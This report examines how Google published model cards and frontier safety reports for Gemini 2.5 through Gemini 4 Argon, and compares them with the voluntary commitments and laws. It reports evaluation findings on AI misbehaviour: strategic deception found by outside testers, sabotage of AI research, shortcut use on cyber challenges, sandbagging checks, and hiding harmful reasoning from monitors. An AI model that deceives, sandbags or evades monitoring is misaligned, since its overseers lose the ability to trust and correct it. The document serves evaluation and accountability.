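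In August the dispute reached British politics. PauseAI, a campaign group that also protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, published a letter from 60 parliamentarians, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". They wanted it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and say when they did their work. (TIME and Fortune both placed the Seoul summit in February 2024, three months too early.)

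Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". A spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release. In April, Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card yet because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish one when the model went into production. In August, Google added that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after March 25.

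### Does a preview count as a release?

Google's main defence rests on the word "experimental", which appears in none of the promises. The White House text applies to "public releases", and a model that Google had offered to hundreds of millions of people is hard to describe as anything else. Google also labelled the March model inconsistently, calling it a "Preview" in the April card and renaming it "Experimental" in May. The model was almost certainly powerful enough to fall within the commitments, since Google advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

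The promises set no deadline, which is a better defence, because read literally they allow a company to publish three weeks or three months after release. But people need to know a model's risks when they start using it, and most readers of the pledges would have expected the information by then. Google could have announced a grace period in its OECD submission of April 22, 2025. Instead, it wrote there that it publishes model cards and technical reports "regularly", and it answered a question about significant new releases by describing its annual progress reports.

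The exceptions agreed in Seoul, for risk and commercial secrecy, do little to excuse Google. It cited neither in its replies to Fortune and TIME, and it later published the Frontier Safety Framework results.

Google fell short most clearly on its promise to explain the role of outsiders. The April card does not mention external testers, and Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model. The expanded card refers to third-party testers without naming them. Google could have kept the promise by saying that nobody outside had tested the model yet, because signatories must explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". Google also gave the UK institute the model too late for its findings to inform the decision to release. This is less clearly a breach, because signatories need only consider outside results "as appropriate"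 and Britain is not Google's home government.

### OpenAI and Meta in the same months

Google's competitors also fell short that spring. In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published its system card 22 days later, the same delay as Google's first card. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism.

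OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The wording of the White House promise gives this argument some support, since the promise covered only models more powerful than the existing state of the art, and OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, in which OpenAI had found some risks that fell below its danger threshold. As Kahn and Nolan observed, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

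OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on April 16, the same day Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared. The safety report for OpenAI's two models was public by the next day.

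## November 2025 to late 2026: From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Since late 2025 Google has published a short card for each model and, for a few of the most capable ones, a separate report on severe risks. Google keeps the cards in one public index, which listed 53 in November 2026: 28 for Gemini models, 15 for the open Gemma models, five for robotics, and five for image, music and video generators. About half are dated 2026. The index gives only the latest date for each card, so it doesn't show when a card first appeared.

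Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card. According to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only", which is also how the company had defended the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not use this argument for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, although that model was also a preview. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* calls it "Gemini 3 Pro Preview". Google published the model's card and risk report in November 2025, the same month it released the model.

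### The Gemini 3 Pro card and the 2019 template

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is eight pages long. In the opening note, Google wrote that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones, and mentioned training data, distribution and intended uses.

The training data section is fuller than the one in the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and now lists where the data came from: public datasets, web crawlers, licensing deals, users of Google's products, Google's own workforce and other AI models. Google still gave no amounts and named no datasets.

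The card now also lists prohibited uses, such as illegal activity and misinformation. These come from Google's policy for all its generative AI, so a developer can't learn from them which legitimate tasks Gemini 3 Pro is bad at.

| Section in the 2019 paper | Status | What the Gemini 3 Pro card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Kept | Architecture, inputs, outputs, hardware and terms of use, but not the model's size |
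| Intended use | Kept | Suitable uses and Google's general list of prohibited ones |
| Factors | Gone | No list of groups, instruments or environments |
| Metrics | Shrunk | One-line descriptions of the safety tests; a separate web page covers the capability tests |
| Evaluation data | Shrunk | A list of benchmarks, with details on the same web page |
| Training data | Kept | Types and sources, without amounts or names |
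| Quantitative analyses | Changed | Benchmark scores, five safety comparisons and CCL results, none of them by group |
| Ethical considerations | Expanded | Content policies, red-teaming, safeguards and severe risks |
| Caveats and recommendations | Shrunk | A few known weaknesses, such as hallucinations, but no suggestions for further tests |

The loss of results by group matters most, because Mitchell and colleagues had made those results the core of the model card. The omission is easier to understand for a general-purpose model, which has no single task with an obvious error rate for each group. But only five months earlier, Google had reported that Gemini models made more unfounded inferences about people with lighter skin in photos. Readers cannot tell from the Gemini 3 Pro card whether that disparity persists.

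The safety comparisons have the same weakness as those for Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google again published only changes from an older model. Policy violations fell by 10.4% for text but rose by 0.2% across languages and by 3.1% for image prompts. Google repeated its earlier assurances about flagged answers and its warning that the tests had changed. One footnote explains how to read a score for "instruction following", which is no longer in the table.

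### How Google reports a critical capability level

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is 26 pages long and covers only severe risks. It applies the third version of the framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan had introduced two months earlier in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). That version added a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation, the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

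Google starts by working out how a model could contribute to severe harm. For cybersecurity, its staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Google then tests the model, and specialists take a closer look if it crosses an alert threshold. If they "cannot rule out" that it has reached a CCL, Google applies safeguards as if it had.

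For Gemini 3 Pro the results were:

| Domain | Main result | CCL reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Accurate answers, but too little novelty and detail to help attackers significantly | No |
| Cybersecurity | 11 of 12 hard challenges solved, but none of 13 newer ones; alert threshold crossed | No |
| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
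| Machine learning research | Better than Gemini 2.5, but well below the alert threshold | No |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges solved | No |

The manipulation result comes from an experiment with 610 people recruited online. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured how much their opinions changed and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. In separate tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

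Gemini 3 Pro came closest to a CCL in cybersecurity. It solved nearly twice as many of the hard challenges as Gemini 2.5 models had. It found unintended shortcuts in two of them, but Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts. Each of these challenges tests one step of an attack, and the test had little room left to show improvement, so Google added 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks. The model could not finish any of them, and Google confirmed from these preliminary results that it was below the CCL.

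*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison that includes Google's two Gemini 3 documents, proposes a useful standard for such reports, which is that an outsider should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. In the cybersecurity case, readers can do this only as far as the alert threshold. After that, they have only a score of zero, which the model would get whether it failed at the first stage of every attack or at the last.

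Google had also redefined the CCL. Under the old definition, a model reached it by cutting the cost of attacks tenfold. Under the new one, a model must give enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google considers this a better guide to real-world danger, and it may be, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a tenfold cut in cost.

The new framework changed the result for CBRN too. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold under the old rules. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a benchmark of biology skills but did not cross the threshold under the new rules. Google kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution.

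The report also covers the readability of the model's written reasoning, which no CCL measures directly. Developers can monitor this text for harmful plans, as long as it reflects what the model is doing. Google rated 99.98% of the transcripts as comprehensible. It disclosed that it penalises long reasoning during training but, with minor exceptions, does not reward or penalise the reasoning's content. This disclosure is useful because a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide harmful reasoning.

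### Outside testers and outside critics

Independent groups tested Gemini 3 Pro with their own methods. One ran about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy and found few overtly harmful answers. Another found the model was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, but could not do so consistently when the task had many steps. Testers rated the potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades.

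The most worrying finding was that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that users might encounter deceptive behaviour in rare situations when the model works as an agent, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation. This argument is reasonable, but the deception finding appears only in the longer report. The card lists the model's scores on the misalignment challenges and notes that it did not reach the CCL.

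All these groups tested an earlier version of the model, which Google described as similar to the final one. Google did not name the groups, although 60 British parliamentarians had asked it to three months earlier. The report does name Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, but that trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

According to a comment on the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the Gemini 3 documents, named testers could confirm at release that Google had its basic facts right and that they had seen no reason for alarm, even if their full reports took longer. When testers are anonymous, readers have to trust Google's summary.

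Google also says little about its training data. The *Google Transparency Report* is part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models checks what developers disclose. Google got no point on how it pays its main sources of licensed data. It could have earned the point by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure, if that was the case, but it answered that it does not publish this information. It also scored zero on the main sources of new data written by people, citing "safety and security reasons". The fuller training data section in the Gemini 3 Pro card would not answer either question.

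### Gemini 3.5: seven pages and a chain of references

The separate report did not immediately become routine. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still listed a safety report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, although Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) has seven pages, and for many topics it only refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card. For the rules on acceptable use, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card, which refers them to the 3.5 card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card. This saves Google from repeating the rules, but a developer who starts with the 3.7 card has to open four documents to find them.

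The 3.5 Flash card devotes only a few sentences to severe risks. Google had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it described as its most generally capable model, and found that it reached no CCL. It judged that 3.5 Flash had no "material increases in performance with respect to Frontier Safety" compared with 3.1 Pro and was therefore unlikely to reach one either. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card also refers to the tests of 3.1 Pro.

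For Flash-Lite, a smaller model, this seems fair enough. For 3.5 Flash it is more questionable. The web version of the card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), gives scores for both models on 13 tests, and 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on ten of them:

| Test | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Coding in a terminal (Terminal-bench 2.1) | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| Multi-step tool use (MCP Atlas) | 83.6% | 78.2% |
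| Financial analysis (Finance Agent v2) | 57.9% | 43.0% |
| Academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 40.2% | 44.4% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 72.1% | 77.1% |

The newer model was better at coding and at working as an agent, the skills that probably matter most for cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google ran extra cybersecurity tests and reported that the model remained below the CCL, but it published no scores from those tests. It mentioned no extra tests for AI research.

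Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models' for coding* (2026) reported that a Gemini 3.5 Pro would follow within a month, but Google's index lists no such model. If Google never released it, the 3.5 series lacked a larger model that might have prompted a full report. Still, Google made 3.5 Flash the default model, and people were using it for much of the work they would otherwise have given to a flagship.

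### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, in two stages. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on September 30 in *Gemini 4 Argon*. At first, only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it, through the Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. On October 13, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

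The index dates the card October 13, and Google published a long safety report with the general release. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to safety the same day in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The public therefore got the model and its main safety document together, unlike with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, at least three times the length of the Gemini 3 Pro report. The section on CBRN risks grew from about three pages to 12, the one on cybersecurity from about three to seven, and the one on harmful manipulation from about three to 15. The report also covers subjects beyond the CCLs, including training, monitoring after launch and the terms of the Fairwind Program.

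Some of the extra length comes from tracked capability levels (TCLs), which Google added to the framework in April 2026. Flynn and colleagues describe them in their updated post as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. The Argon report includes TCL assessments for CBRN and for loss of control, meaning the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A result can now show that a model has become more dangerous in some respect even if it has not reached a CCL.

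The CBRN section also covers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them. This check is important for the rest of the report because every verdict of "not reached" relies on low scores reflecting low ability.

Google's main findings are that Argon does not significantly accelerate AI research as a whole, and that it is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had relied on a benchmark of a few engineering tasks and reasoned that a model with a low score was unlikely to speed up AI progress. The Argon report adds a broader assessment of how the research is changing. This is better evidence of whether a model has reached the CCL, but outsiders can do little to check it because most of the relevant facts are internal to Google.

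Each of the three chapters on misuse has a section on independent testing. The report also includes an overview of that testing and a separate section on Google's work with other third parties. The final chapters examine the model's alignment, including whether it cheats on tasks or exceeds its instructions. The Argon report devotes about 30 pages to loss of control, whereas Google had covered misalignment in Gemini 3 Pro in about four.

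### What the law requires

Only voluntary commitments applied when Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. Google has also signed the accompanying code of practice. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

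That name is very close to the title of the Argon report, and the Gemini 3 Pro report already used the term "systemic risk". The code may well have influenced both documents. But the similar titles alone aren't proof that Google wrote the longer report because of the law, and Google was already publishing results under its own framework before the EU's rules applied.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to requiring model cards. By the time they deploy a new model, frontier developers must publish a transparency report that covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may put all of this in a model card or system card. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish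 safety frameworks from January 1, 2027.

SB 53 also sets a deadline and defines deployment, which the voluntary commitments did not. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would have found it hard to fit the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro into that exception. Argon's limited release is less clear-cut, but the defenders in the Fairwind Program were third parties who used the model in their work, so Google may have had to publish a transparency report on September 30 rather than October 13.
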